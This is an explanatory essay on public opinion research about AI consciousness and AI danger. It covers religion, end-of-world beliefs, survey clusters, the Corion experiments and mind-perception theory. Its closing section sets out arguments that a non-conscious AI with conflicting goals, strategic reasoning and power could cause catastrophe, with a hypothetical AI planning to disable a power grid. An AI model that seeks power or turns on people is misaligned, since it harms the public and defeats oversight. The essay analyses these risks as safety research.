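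*God or the Machine?* (2026) describes two surveys that measured religiosity. The first examined its association with anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The researchers then asked 411 religious Americans whether they saw AI as a threat, using more refined measures of religiosity. Taken together, the surveys linked higher religiosity to more negative attitudes to AI. Because everyone in the American sample was religious, that survey can't show how religious people differ from atheists.

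The researchers considered three possible reasons for the link in the American sample: moral progressivism; the belief that God created humans in his image, which could make a humanlike machine seem like a rival or an insult; and aversion to "playing God", meaning discomfort with people interfering in matters thought to belong to God or nature. They conclude that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape the relationship. A person who dislikes AI for such reasons may not expect it to kill anyone, so these results don't measure belief that AI will cause human extinction.

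Religious people aren't hostile to AI everywhere. Fel and Kozak (2025), of the Catholic University of Lublin in Poland, compared how Christians, non-Christians and non-believers feel about AI. Christians' feelings were moderate and slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings. The studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that anxiety about AI isn't a general feature of Christianity.

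### Taking advice from AI

Religious Americans are also more willing to ask a chatbot for moral advice. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, all recruited through Prolific. Respondents rated how religious they considered themselves and separately reported how often they prayed and attended services. The researchers averaged the prayer and attendance answers into a score for religious practice.

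People who scored higher on either measure tended to ask AI for moral advice more often, but religious practice was a better predictor than self-rated religiosity. The correlation with asking was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September for practice, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for self-rated religiosity. The regression coefficient for practice was 0.30 (± 0.12) in both surveys, controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics. Practice and asking AI are both scored from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more), so a person who prays and attends services every day would score about 1.8 points higher on asking AI than someone who never does either.

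Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice mostly because they ask many sources for it. Zheng and colleagues also asked how often people consulted 13 other sources, none of them AI or explicitly religious. Controlling for this lowered the coefficient for religious practice from 0.32 to 0.06 in the March survey and from 0.36 to 0.12 in the September one. These figures don't adjust for age and the other traits.

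In the September survey, people who practised their religion more also saw chatbots as more humanlike (correlation 0.22), and the link remained significant after the researchers controlled for demographic traits. This is the clearest sign in these surveys of a connection between religion and seeing something like a mind in AI, but it is modest, and a person can find a chatbot humanlike without thinking it conscious. Religious people also consulted chatbots more, but seeing them as humanlike did not explain this once the researchers controlled for the general habit of seeking advice.

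Religious leaders have been much less welcoming. Zheng and colleagues note that the Vatican has warned against substituting human artefacts for God, and that Pope Leo XIV has cautioned against treating AI as an oracle. Catholic.com introduced an AI "priest" in 2024 but withdrew the title within two days after a public backlash. Religious leaders may be warning against AI advisers partly because their congregations already use them.

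In eight experiments with 2,462 participants, published by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright in 2023, thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations on choices such as food, films, investments and dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which lowers their preference for human advice. In 2024 Don Moore and colleagues questioned the finding in a letter to the same journal. I would not put much weight on the finding until independent teams have repeated it, particularly since psychologists have often failed to reproduce the effects of briefly reminding people of an idea.

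Even if the effect is real, it concerns everyday recommendations. Someone can trust an AI system to choose a film and still fear what a much more capable one might do, so the findings on advice are compatible with the Chilean and American findings on anxiety.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

The religious doctrines most directly relevant to beliefs about AI danger are those about the end of the world. Matthew Billet, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, developed a questionnaire on end-of-world beliefs with Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan. Their paper, *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main survey of 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The main survey ran in mid-2025, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday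 Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

About a third of the sample believed that the world would end in their lifetime, but they did not all expect human extinction. Billet told the German broadcaster DW, for its *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people use "the end of the world" to mean extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, perhaps into a utopia, and others the physical destruction of the Earth.

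The questionnaire has 25 items and measures five dimensions of belief. The table combines results from StudyFinds, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, and Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*.

| Dimension | What it measures | How religious groups differed | What higher scores went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Muslims and evangelicals high, non-religious people lowest | Seeing global risks as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
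| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Little difference | Seeing global risks as more severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Muslims and evangelicals high, non-religious people lowest | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | Muslims highest | More support for extreme action |
| Feeling about the end | Whether it will be good or bad | Muslims and evangelicals most positive | More tolerance of risk, and more support for extreme action |

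After answering these items, each respondent read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Respondents said how severe they thought the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of America's national income on the problem, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

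People who expect humans to end the world soon, through war or runaway technology, tend to think today's global risks are severe, because they see those risks as the way the world would end and think governments might still prevent it. People who think the end is near also tend to support extreme action.

People who expect God to end the world were less willing to support extreme action. Billet told DW that those who see the end as the fulfilment of prophecy are unwilling to take costly steps to prevent global risks. If God has decided on the end, trying to prevent it would be futile, and some believers might think it wrong. They don't necessarily consider the risks small, since the published results link belief in a divine cause to less support for action but not to lower estimates of severity.

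People can expect the world to end soon and also expect God to end it, and evangelicals and Muslims scored high on both beliefs. Expecting the end soon goes with more support for drastic action, while expecting God to bring it about goes with less, so the two beliefs could partly cancel out in the same person. A poll that recorded only whether people were evangelical might therefore find little difference in support for action, even though these beliefs mattered a great deal. Evangelicals could also be more alarmed by AI than other Christians, as they were in 2023, without being more supportive of drastic measures against it.

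UC Irvine's announcement simplifies these results in two ways. It says that people who expect the end to be near and caused by humans perceive more risk and support more extreme action. In Petrova's account, support for extreme action is linked to expecting the end soon, while belief in a human cause is linked only to perceived risk. The announcement also says that believers in a divine cause were less likely to support "preventive measures", but these included martial law, and someone who rejects martial law may still accept safety tests for AI models.

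The evidence is thinner for technological risks, a category that covered AI and disinformation together. The researchers divided 1,409 respondents among five categories, so about 280 people will have read about this one. A correlation in a sample that size has a margin of error of about 0.12, so only fairly strong links would be clear. The universities' announcements combine the results for all five categories. Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see risks "like climate change, pandemics or AI" as more severe and want costly action to stop them. That supports applying the general pattern to AI, but it doesn't show whether belief in a divine cause matters as much for AI as for natural disasters. It might matter less, since few people associate software companies with prophecy, or more, if believers see AI as a false god.

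According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, a correlation of about 0.39. That is a large share for an opinion survey, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. StudyFinds compares it with the less than 6% that political conservatism explained, but that figure is for variation in end-of-world beliefs, not in perceived risk. The comparison therefore doesn't show that these beliefs matter more than politics. Better evidence that they matter is that they still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism and other traits.

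Petrova describes a result that puzzled the researchers. People who thought the end of the world would be good were more tolerant of global risks, as one would expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action against them. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain the result. Billet suggested to DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress other people. That explains the tolerance better than the support for action. Perhaps some people who welcome the end also welcome upheaval, and approve of martial law or a revolution for that reason rather than to reduce risk.

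End-of-world beliefs were generally weaker among older people, which fits YouGov's 2023 finding that the young were more concerned about the end of the human race. But these beliefs didn't weaken with age among evangelicals, and they seemed to grow stronger with age among Muslims. If concern about AI follows the same pattern, the age gap YouGov found should be smaller among evangelicals and Muslims than among other people.

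All of this evidence is observational, so a gloomy temperament might lead people both to expect the end and to see every risk as severe, although the researchers' adjustment for neuroticism makes that less likely. Work on climate change is also a reason for caution. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study, describes the evidence on end-time beliefs and climate attitudes as mixed. It cites research on young American evangelicals, many of whom saw the apocalypse as renewal rather than destruction.

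### Beyond mostly Christian countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries where Christianity is the largest religion. The Chilean survey covers Latin America, but Chile is historically Catholic. In Britain, Waite and Spencer combined Jews, Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs and Buddhists into one group of 481 people, which could hide large differences between them. Zheng and colleagues' two American samples included 13 Hindus and Buddhists in total.

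Billet and colleagues' research included only Christians, Jews, Muslims and non-religious people. These religions share a belief that history moves in one direction towards an end. In many Hindu and Buddhist traditions, worlds arise and pass away in cycles, and people are reborn. Asking how soon the world will end means something different to someone who expects another world to follow, and extinction may be a different kind of loss. Petrova reports that the research could usefully extend to such cultures. Canadians think about the end of the world in much the same ways as Americans do, but UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether those beliefs predict Canadians' responses to global risks.

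Muslims in the American sample had the highest average scores on all five dimensions. But Muslims are a small minority in the United States, and many are immigrants or the children of immigrants, so their answers are weak evidence of what Muslims in Indonesia or Egypt think about the end of the world, and even weaker evidence of what Muslims in those countries think about AI.

The strongest evidence from outside the Christian world concerns the use of AI. Karataş and Cutright also examined data from 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers, and the pattern matched their experimental results. However, countries also differ in wealth, banking and other ways besides religion, and using an automated adviser doesn't show what someone believes about AI consciousness or extinction.

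The results on techno-animism may generalize least well across cultures. The AIMS team based its measure on qualitative research in Japan by Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok, but has used it mainly with Americans. In Japan, Shinto tradition holds that spirits can inhabit natural objects and sometimes manufactured ones, so a person could agree that a robot contains a spirit without believing anything unusual or thinking that the robot can suffer. An American who agreed would be departing from what most people around them believe. The link between techno-animism and moral concern for AI might therefore be weaker in Japan, or it might reflect a long-standing courtesy towards objects that has little to do with consciousness.

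## Whether the same people hold both beliefs

Age, technical background and religiosity help predict who thinks AI is conscious and who thinks it is dangerous, but they don't show how often one person thinks both. Headline poll figures don't show this either. In the November 2026 AIMS wave, 17% of American adults thought some existing AI is sentient. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Everyone in the 17% could also be concerned, or nobody in it could be, since 27% of adults were unconcerned or had no opinion.

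If everyone who thinks AI is sentient were also concerned, the correlation between the two beliefs would be 0.28. If none of them were, it would be −0.74. If the beliefs were independent, 73% of the people who think AI is sentient would be concerned, and about 12% of all adults would hold both beliefs.

In the polls, 73% of Americans worry about human survival and 17% think AI is sentient. Even if everyone in the second group is also in the first, roughly three quarters or more of worried Americans do not say that any AI is sentient today. The polls had different samples, but errors of a few points would barely change that. To measure the actual overlap, researchers need both answers from the same people.

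### Two clusters of answers

Pauketat and colleagues collected such answers from the 1,099 American adults in the 2023 supplement to AIMS. They averaged the answers into eight scores, three of them about danger:

- The risk score combines agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction, agreement that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues, and disagreement that humanity will be able to control powerful AI.
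- The perceived threat score averages the three AIMS statements that robots/AIs may be harmful.
- The caution score averages support for global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids.

People who scored high on one of these tended to score high on the other two. The other five scores were also positively correlated with one another. They covered how much mind people saw in language models, trust, positive feelings and moral concern for AI, including language models that might one day suffer. The two groups of scores were negatively correlated, so people with more fear tended to see less mind in language models and have less trust and moral concern. Agreement that AIs should be subservient to humans didn't clearly belong to either group.

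These clusters group questions and don't divide the public into two camps. Height and hair length are negatively correlated among adults, because men tend to be taller and have shorter hair, but many tall people have long hair. How many people both fear AI and believe it has a mind depends on how strong the negative correlation between the two is.

Two of the scores also fit their clusters less neatly than their names suggest. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) traces the survey's proposed bans partly to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called in 2021 for a moratorium on creating conscious machines because they might suffer. Someone who shares that worry would support a ban on sentient AI for the machines' sake and so score higher on caution, which counts towards the fear cluster. In the other cluster, the items about suffering language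 models begin with "if", so someone certain that chatbots feel nothing can agree with all of them.

Bullock and colleagues analysed the same 1,099 answers and averaged agreement with the extinction statement and the three statements about harm. The four answers were so consistent that the average correlation between pairs must be about 0.65. This is useful because most evidence on overlap measures perceived threat and doesn't mention extinction. People who expect extinction usually see the lesser threats too, although agreement with the extinction statement was lower on average (3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations).

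Their combined risk score correlated at −0.43 with trust in AI, which is strong for an opinion survey. The link is unsurprising because "I trust robots" comes close to meaning "robots won't harm me", so the two scores partly measure the same opinion in opposite directions. The separate link between danger and consciousness depends on what the mind score includes.

### What counts as a mind

The supplement's mind score averages ratings of 14 capacities that current language models might have. Only two, having feelings and experiencing emotions, concern feeling. Being friendly with humans, upholding human values, and maintaining human-safe goals are also on the list, and rating a chatbot highly on these is nearly the same as saying it isn't dangerous. A person who thinks chatbots are safe will therefore seem to see more mind in them. Part of the negative link between the mind score and fear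 would then come from which capacities the score includes.

Three other items in the score, seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals, come close to describing a dangerous AI. Suppose one respondent rates the three reassuring capacities at 90 out of 100, these three at 10, and the other eight at 50, and a second respondent does the reverse. Both get a mind score of 50, even though they differ on what matters most for fear, with the first thinking language models are harmless helpers and the second thinking they are schemers.

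A high score mostly means that a person considers language models competent and well behaved. When Pauketat and colleagues checked which ratings went together, the largest group combined the friendly and human-safe items with rationality and analytical thinking, and the feeling items were separate from it.

A better test uses the main AIMS survey, whose mind score has four items: experiencing emotions, having feelings, thinking analytically and being rational. Pauketat and colleagues published the correlations of this score and several related ones with perceived threat in their paper on imagined futures with sentient AI, using the 2021 and 2023 waves combined.

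| Score or forecast, 2021 and 2023 | What it contains | Correlation with perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | Emotions, feelings, analysis, rationality | −0.15 |
| Anthropomorphism | Consciousness in robots, a mind of its own in computers, intentions in AIs, emotions in digital simulations | −0.10 |
| Techno-animism | Spirits in artificial beings | −0.13 |
| AI welfare will be an important issue | Forecast for a world with widespread sentient AI | −0.14 |
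| Advocacy for AI rights will be necessary | Forecast for the same world | −0.18 |

Every correlation is still negative even though none of these scores has an item about safety or friendliness, so the odd items in the supplement can't be the whole explanation. But the correlations are weak. If both scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of −0.15 means that about 45% of the people in the upper half for mind perception are also in the upper half for perceived threat, compared with 50% if there were no link.

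No score in the table measures feeling alone. Half of the four-item mind score is about reasoning, and the anthropomorphism score, which comes closest to asking about consciousness, also covers intentions and having a mind of one's own. Pauketat and colleagues have made the raw answers from both waves public, so another researcher could correlate just the two feeling items with threat, or count the people who said yes to sentience and also agreed that AI may be harmful. The count would be more useful than another correlation between averages, because most readers who ask whether the same people hold both beliefs want to know how many do.

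The correlations allow a rough estimate until someone publishes the actual overlap. If thinking AI is sentient (17% of adults) and worrying about survival (73%) had a correlation of −0.15, about 10% of adults would hold both beliefs, and 58% of those who think AI is sentient would be worried about survival, compared with 76% of everyone else. With a correlation of −0.10, the 58% becomes 63%. This estimate applies correlations from 2021 and 2023 to differently worded questions from 2026. Yes-or-no answers also tend to correlate more weakly than scores do, which would bring the 58% closer to 73%. So most Americans who think AI is already sentient probably also worry about what it could do to humanity, though they seem to worry a little less often than other Americans.

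### Fear, use or liking

Pauketat and colleagues offer two explanations of the negative link in the supplement. Fear might make people less willing to see a mind in AI, or seeing a mind in AI might make people less afraid. A third possibility is that something else, such as using AI a lot or liking it, strengthens one belief and weakens the other.

Exposure to AI, at least as AIMS measures it, explains very little of the link between seeing more mind in AI and seeing less threat from it. People with more exposure do see more mind in AI and slightly less threat. But the published correlations imply that the correlation between mind and threat is still −0.13 among people with equal exposure, compared with −0.15 overall.

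Liking AI is a better candidate explanation for the link between mind perception and fear. Fear correlates much more strongly with distrust than with seeing no mind, and in the supplement the people who saw more mind also trusted AI more. If mind perception and trust correlated at 0.35, for example, then given the −0.43 correlation between trust and fear, trust alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15 between mind perception and fear (0.35 × −0.43), even if neither directly affected the other. On this account, people who like AI are more likely to believe both that it has an inner life and that it means no harm. That is plausible, but correlations can't confirm it.

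Experiments can show more, because the researcher changes one belief and watches what happens to the other.

### A fictional assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports the most direct experiments. Pauketat and three co-authors gave 2,702 American adults a description of Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks things up. Some read that Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on at any time and choose its own goals, and when a cool breeze came in, it dropped its calculations to read about wind. Others read that Corion was sentient and that the same breeze gave it intense pleasure. The comparison groups read matching statements that Corion had no independence or no feelings.

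All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home. They rated how much mind Corion had and answered the AIMS questions on how people should treat robots/AIs in general and whether robots/AIs may be harmful.

In the first experiment, the autonomy description raised Corion's average mind rating by about 28 points out of 100. In the second, the sentience description raised it by about 45. The effects on perceived harm from AI were much smaller. The table gives them in standard deviations, and the values for the last two experiments were calculated from the published test statistics.

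| Experiment | People | Autonomy description | Sentience description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Harm up by 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Harm up by 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Harm up by about 0.24 | No detectable change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Harm up by about 0.11 | No detectable change |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing a mind in AI makes people less afraid of it. If the −0.15 correlation in AIMS reflected such an effect, raising mind perception by 45 points should lower perceived threat by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Perceived harm instead rose by half a point in the second experiment. The fourth experiment was large enough to give a fairly precise estimate, and the true effect of its sentience description is unlikely to be more than about 0.3 points in either direction.

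If describing Corion as sentient had a calming effect, that effect should have appeared in people's answers about harm. People rated Corion's mind, while the harm questions were about robots/AIs in general, so a reader may well have treated Corion as a gentle exception. But opinions of Corion evidently carried over to other machines, since the autonomy description made people see more harm in AI generally and both descriptions increased moral concern for AI generally.

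The sentience description raised perceived harm in the second experiment but not in the third and fourth. The researchers suggest that the news had changed, since they ran the third experiment after ChatGPT came out, and that people assume a feeling machine has a will of its own. The second explanation fits the data better. In the second experiment, the description didn't mention independence, but people who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy 37 points higher than people who read that it had none. In the third and fourth experiments, everyone also read whether Corion was autonomous, which left less to assume, and the effect on harm disappeared. Exploratory analyses of the fourth experiment also support this explanation.

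It would also help explain why most Americans in the May 2024 survey thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it. That opinion is compatible with the negative correlation in AIMS, because it is about two hypothetical kinds of AI, whereas the correlation is about how different people view existing AI. Someone can believe that conscious AI would be frightening and also that today's chatbots are unconscious but frightening for other reasons.

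The autonomy effect is more consistent, but it shrank with each test, and in the largest sample it barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. All the participants came from Prolific, whose users see less risk from AI than other Americans. Random assignment keeps that difference from biasing the comparison between groups, but the effects might be larger or smaller in the country as a whole. The story of an overworked Corion probably also made people in every group feel some sympathy for it, which most people don't feel when they read about AI in the news.

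Earlier studies also suggest that AI with feelings can unsettle people. One found that an AI that could both think and feel was scarier than one that could do only one. In another, people playing a game where they chose whether to cooperate trusted robots that expressed moral values more than robots that expressed emotions. Perceiving a mind in a robot can make the same person both happy and uneasy. These results suggest that attributing feelings to AI does not reliably produce affection.

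### Companions, tools and machines

Corion is fictional, and people may react differently to a chatbot they use. Chen, Kim and colleagues examined real language models in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The fourth watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the models learn from data, but differed in one section.

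Afterwards, participants rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. A second study of 604 people, nine months later, found the same. A few minutes of video can therefore lead people to attribute more mental capacities to a technology they already know. Some of the increase may not reflect a change of belief, because the companion video described language models as having agency and intentions, and participants may have repeated what they had just heard.

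The other two videos, which presented models as machines or tools, affected people's trust in what the models produce and their feelings towards them, but not the mental capacities they attributed to them. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the liking explanation, in which feeling warmer towards a model leads people to attribute more mind to it. People's existing attitudes, built up over years, could still shape both trust and mind perception.

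Chen and colleagues measured trust, general feelings and confidence in using language models, along with how humanlike the models seemed. They did not measure perceived danger, and someone can trust a chatbot's answer about train times and still expect a more powerful successor to be dangerous. A follow-up study could show the same videos and then ask about extinction. If the companion video raised mind ratings and lowered fear, the AIMS correlation might partly reflect companies advertising chatbots as friendly companions. If it raised mind ratings without changing fear, people's beliefs about AI minds and AI danger would look more independent than the two clusters suggest.

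### Does fear reduce moral concern?

There is less evidence on the opposite effect, whether fearing AI changes how much of a mind people see in it. This matters because Pauketat and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023 that public attention to the risks of AI could reduce people's moral consideration for it. If they are right, successful campaigns about extinction would make people less willing to protect a machine that turned out to be able to suffer.

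The evidence is mostly correlational. In the 2023 supplement, support for a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs was higher among people who scored high on mind perception and moral concern, and lower among those who scored high on risk. In the main 2023 wave, perceived threat had risen since 2021 and moral consideration had fallen on several items. But the fall was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and moral concern for particular kinds of AI, such as animal-like companion robots, had risen.

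The first wave gives less support than later summaries imply to the idea that the same people hold both beliefs. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that caution about developing sentient AI did not correlate with moral consideration for sentient AI. More cautious people did tend to predict that the welfare of sentient AIs would matter less as a social issue in the future and that advocacy for them would be less necessary. They might predict this because they expect the bans they support to prevent sentient AI from existing.

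Changes over time are also inconclusive. Perceived threat and mind perception both rose between 2021 and 2023, the opposite of what should happen if fear suppresses mind perception and nothing else changes. Since then, threat has kept rising while ratings of AI's feelings have fallen back, which is consistent with the trade-off.

The Corion experiments are more informative. A few sentences describing Corion as autonomous made people, on average, see more harm in AI and agree more that robots/AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. In the first experiment, concern for how people treat AIs rose more (0.44 standard deviations) than perceived harm did (0.28). Moral concern might have risen further if people had not also become more afraid, but the experiments show that a message about AI can increase both.

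The kind of fear may matter as well. A 2022 study by Pauketat and Anthis, which they summarise in their paper on imagined futures, separated threats to people's safety and resources from threats to human identity, the sense that humanlike machines make people less special. People who felt that their safety and resources were more threatened gave less support to policies protecting AI welfare. Strong identity threat was associated with seeing more mind in AI, perhaps because a machine has to seem somewhat like us before it can threaten our uniqueness. Moderate identity threat was associated with more support for AI rights. An average of the two kinds of threat would show a weak link with mind perception, like the one in AIMS, even if each kind had a clear link in opposite directions. The AIMS statements are worded only in terms of whether AI "may be harmful", so they can't separate the two.

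Researchers could test this properly by randomly assigning people to read either a warning about extinction or something unrelated, then asking how much mind they see in AI and how people should treat it. They have begun to study how warnings affect perceptions of danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, covering how likely people thought catastrophe was, how confident they were, and how much priority they would give to preventing it. Surveys like this one could easily add a few questions about machine minds and the treatment of AI. With a comparison group that heard a different talk, the answers would show whether alarm about AI makes people care less about it or whether alarmed people already cared less.

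## Why people judge consciousness and danger on different grounds

Beliefs about AI consciousness and AI danger are only weakly correlated, and research on how people think about minds helps explain why. People often distinguish what a thing can feel from what it can think and do. Consciousness is mainly a question of what an AI can feel, while danger is mainly a question of its abilities and aims, so someone can think an AI is dangerous without thinking it is conscious, or the reverse.

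### Agency and experience

The Harvard psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner drew this distinction in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) from surveys on a website. Visitors compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, a visitor answered one question, such as which character is better able to feel pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The psychologists collected 2,399 completed surveys on 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character the visitor liked more.

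The psychologists then used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. The 18 capacities formed two groups. The first, which they called experience, contained hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, which they called agency, contained self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Visitors credited God with a lot of agency and little experience.

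Agency and experience correlated with different moral judgments. Visitors' judgments of which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Their judgments of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Gray and colleagues relate this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them.

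People who worry that AI will kill people are thinking of it as an agent, while those who worry that it will suffer are thinking of it as a patient. The answers about God suggest that people can easily imagine a very powerful being that never feels hungry or afraid, and they may think of a powerful AI the same way. This is an inference, because the psychologists didn't ask which characters were dangerous.

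### One dimension, three or five

Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had psychology students in Sydney rate at least 40 things each, from rocks, chairs and viruses to gorillas, Google and adult humans. In all four studies, a single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed mind, was enough to describe the answers and accounted for about 80% to 85% of the variation. Three of the groups had fewer than 40 students.

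Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objected that the agency group lumped planning and self-control together with memory and morality. He had people rate more capacities, up to 60 in one study, and usually found three dimensions: affect (feelings such as pain and joy), moral and mental regulation (having values and deliberating), and reality interaction (perceiving, remembering and communicating). Under some conditions he found five, because affect split into negative and positive feelings and regulation split into moral and social thinking.

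How people think about minds also varies by culture. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) found that American and Canadian answers fell into two groups, agency and experience, while Fijian answers fell into three, including one about social relationships.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers ask people to rate. An adult human outscores a rock on every capacity, so a list with many rocks and chairs tends to produce one large dimension. Even in the 2007 results, experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%. Finer distinctions appear only when researchers ask about many capacities, and Tzelios and colleagues used just 11 across their four studies.

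### What Americans saw in language models

Researchers need everyone to rate the same kind of machine to learn whether people separate feeling from agency in AI. In their 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues had people rate language models on the 14 capacities that make up its mind score. Sorting the capacities into three groups fit the answers best. On a standard measure of misfit, where 0.08 or less is good, one group scored 0.174, two groups 0.117 and three groups 0.060.

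The table gives the loadings of nine of the 14 capacities. A loading measures how closely a capacity is associated with a group, with 0 meaning no association.

| Capacity of language models, May to July 2023 | Feeling | Self-direction | Cognitive and relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Emotions | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Power-seeking | 0.02 | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| Motivations of their own | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
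| Choosing their own goals | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Self-awareness | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Analytical thinking | −0.31 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Friendliness to humans | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.85 |
| Keeping to human-safe goals | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.87 |

The traits that Gray and colleagues grouped as agency did not all go together in people's views of language models. People who thought the models were good at reasoning also tended to think them friendly and safe, but this was largely unrelated to whether they thought the models sought power. Seeking power and deciding goals had almost no connection with the feeling group. Someone who rates a model at 80 out of 100 for seeking power and 5 for having feelings can therefore consistently see it as an agent with its own plans and no inner life, though this opinion is perhaps unusual.

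People also associated friendliness with analytical thinking rather than feelings, so they seem to regard a chatbot's warmth as one of its skills. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people could use the distinction between skills and feelings to deny moral concern to a machine that did have feelings.

Feeling and self-direction are not completely separate. The two feeling items have loadings of about 0.25 on self-direction, so people who attribute feelings to language models also tend to attribute a little more will to them. The feeling group contains only these two items, which mean nearly the same thing and would go together whatever people thought about machines. The researchers suggest studying how each group relates to fear of AI, but they have not published results on this.

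People may also rely on different evidence for each belief. In an experiment described in Scientific American, people were more willing to attribute subjective experience to a creature with a humanlike body, whether a computer chip or a brain controlled it. A language model has no body, so it lacks one of the cues that lead people to think something can feel. But news about what AI can do bears directly on danger. Between 2021 and 2026, a great deal of new evidence emerged about AI's abilities and very little about whether it feels anything. That would help explain why perceived threat rose in AIMS over those years while belief in sentient AI stayed flat.

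### Why an unfeeling machine could be dangerous

Psychology can show that people separate consciousness from danger, but not that they are right to. The best-known argument that they are right comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his example, you analyse a program's code and find that running it will destroy humanity. You then learn that running it will also create machine consciousness. Russell says that this should not change your prediction at all. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes this argument.

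His wider explanation of AI risk doesn't depend on consciousness either. As Wladawsky-Berger (2022) summarises it, engineers usually build AI by specifying an objective and making the machine good at achieving it. A more intelligent machine is more likely to succeed, so a badly specified objective becomes more harmful as the machine improves, even if the machine does exactly what its designers asked.

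Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make a similar case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They list three features that make an AI system a possible cause of catastrophe: its goals conflict with ours, it can reason strategically about how others will respond, and it has at least moderate power to act in the world. They say such a system needn't be conscious or evil, or hate anyone.

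Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist who also builds AI systems, treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales. He imagines a magic wand that makes an AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. A system about as clever as a mouse would become conscious but stay about that clever, so it could hardly end the world. He concludes that consciousness alone doesn't create extinction risk.

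VanRullen also placed existing systems low on the intelligence scale, a judgment that is now outdated. Salib and Goldstein recount that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it considered too good at exploiting security flaws to release publicly. But his argument also applies to capable systems, because if the wand made a dangerous system conscious, the system would already have been dangerous.

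Russell's thought experiment assumes you already know what the program will do, which is a weakness because nobody can read the future behaviour of a large neural network from its code. Safety researchers have to make predictions from incomplete evidence, and consciousness might be a useful clue even if it causes nothing. Suppose that 30% of conscious AI systems would turn on people, compared with 10% of unconscious ones. Learning that a system is conscious should raise your estimate of the chance that it will turn on people to 30%. If you had already found the system's detailed plan to disable the power grid, learning that it was conscious would not change that estimate.

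Russell is right that consciousness is irrelevant to danger once we know how a system will behave. Before then, it matters only if conscious systems tend to have different abilities or motives from unconscious ones.

### Empathy, self-interest and ability

Consciousness might make AI safer. A being that has never felt pain may be unable to understand why it matters to others. VanRullen cites several researchers who think conscious AI would be less inclined to hurt people because it could empathise with them. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has compared AI without this capacity to a sociopath. At least two companies aim to promote artificial consciousness to reduce extinction risk.

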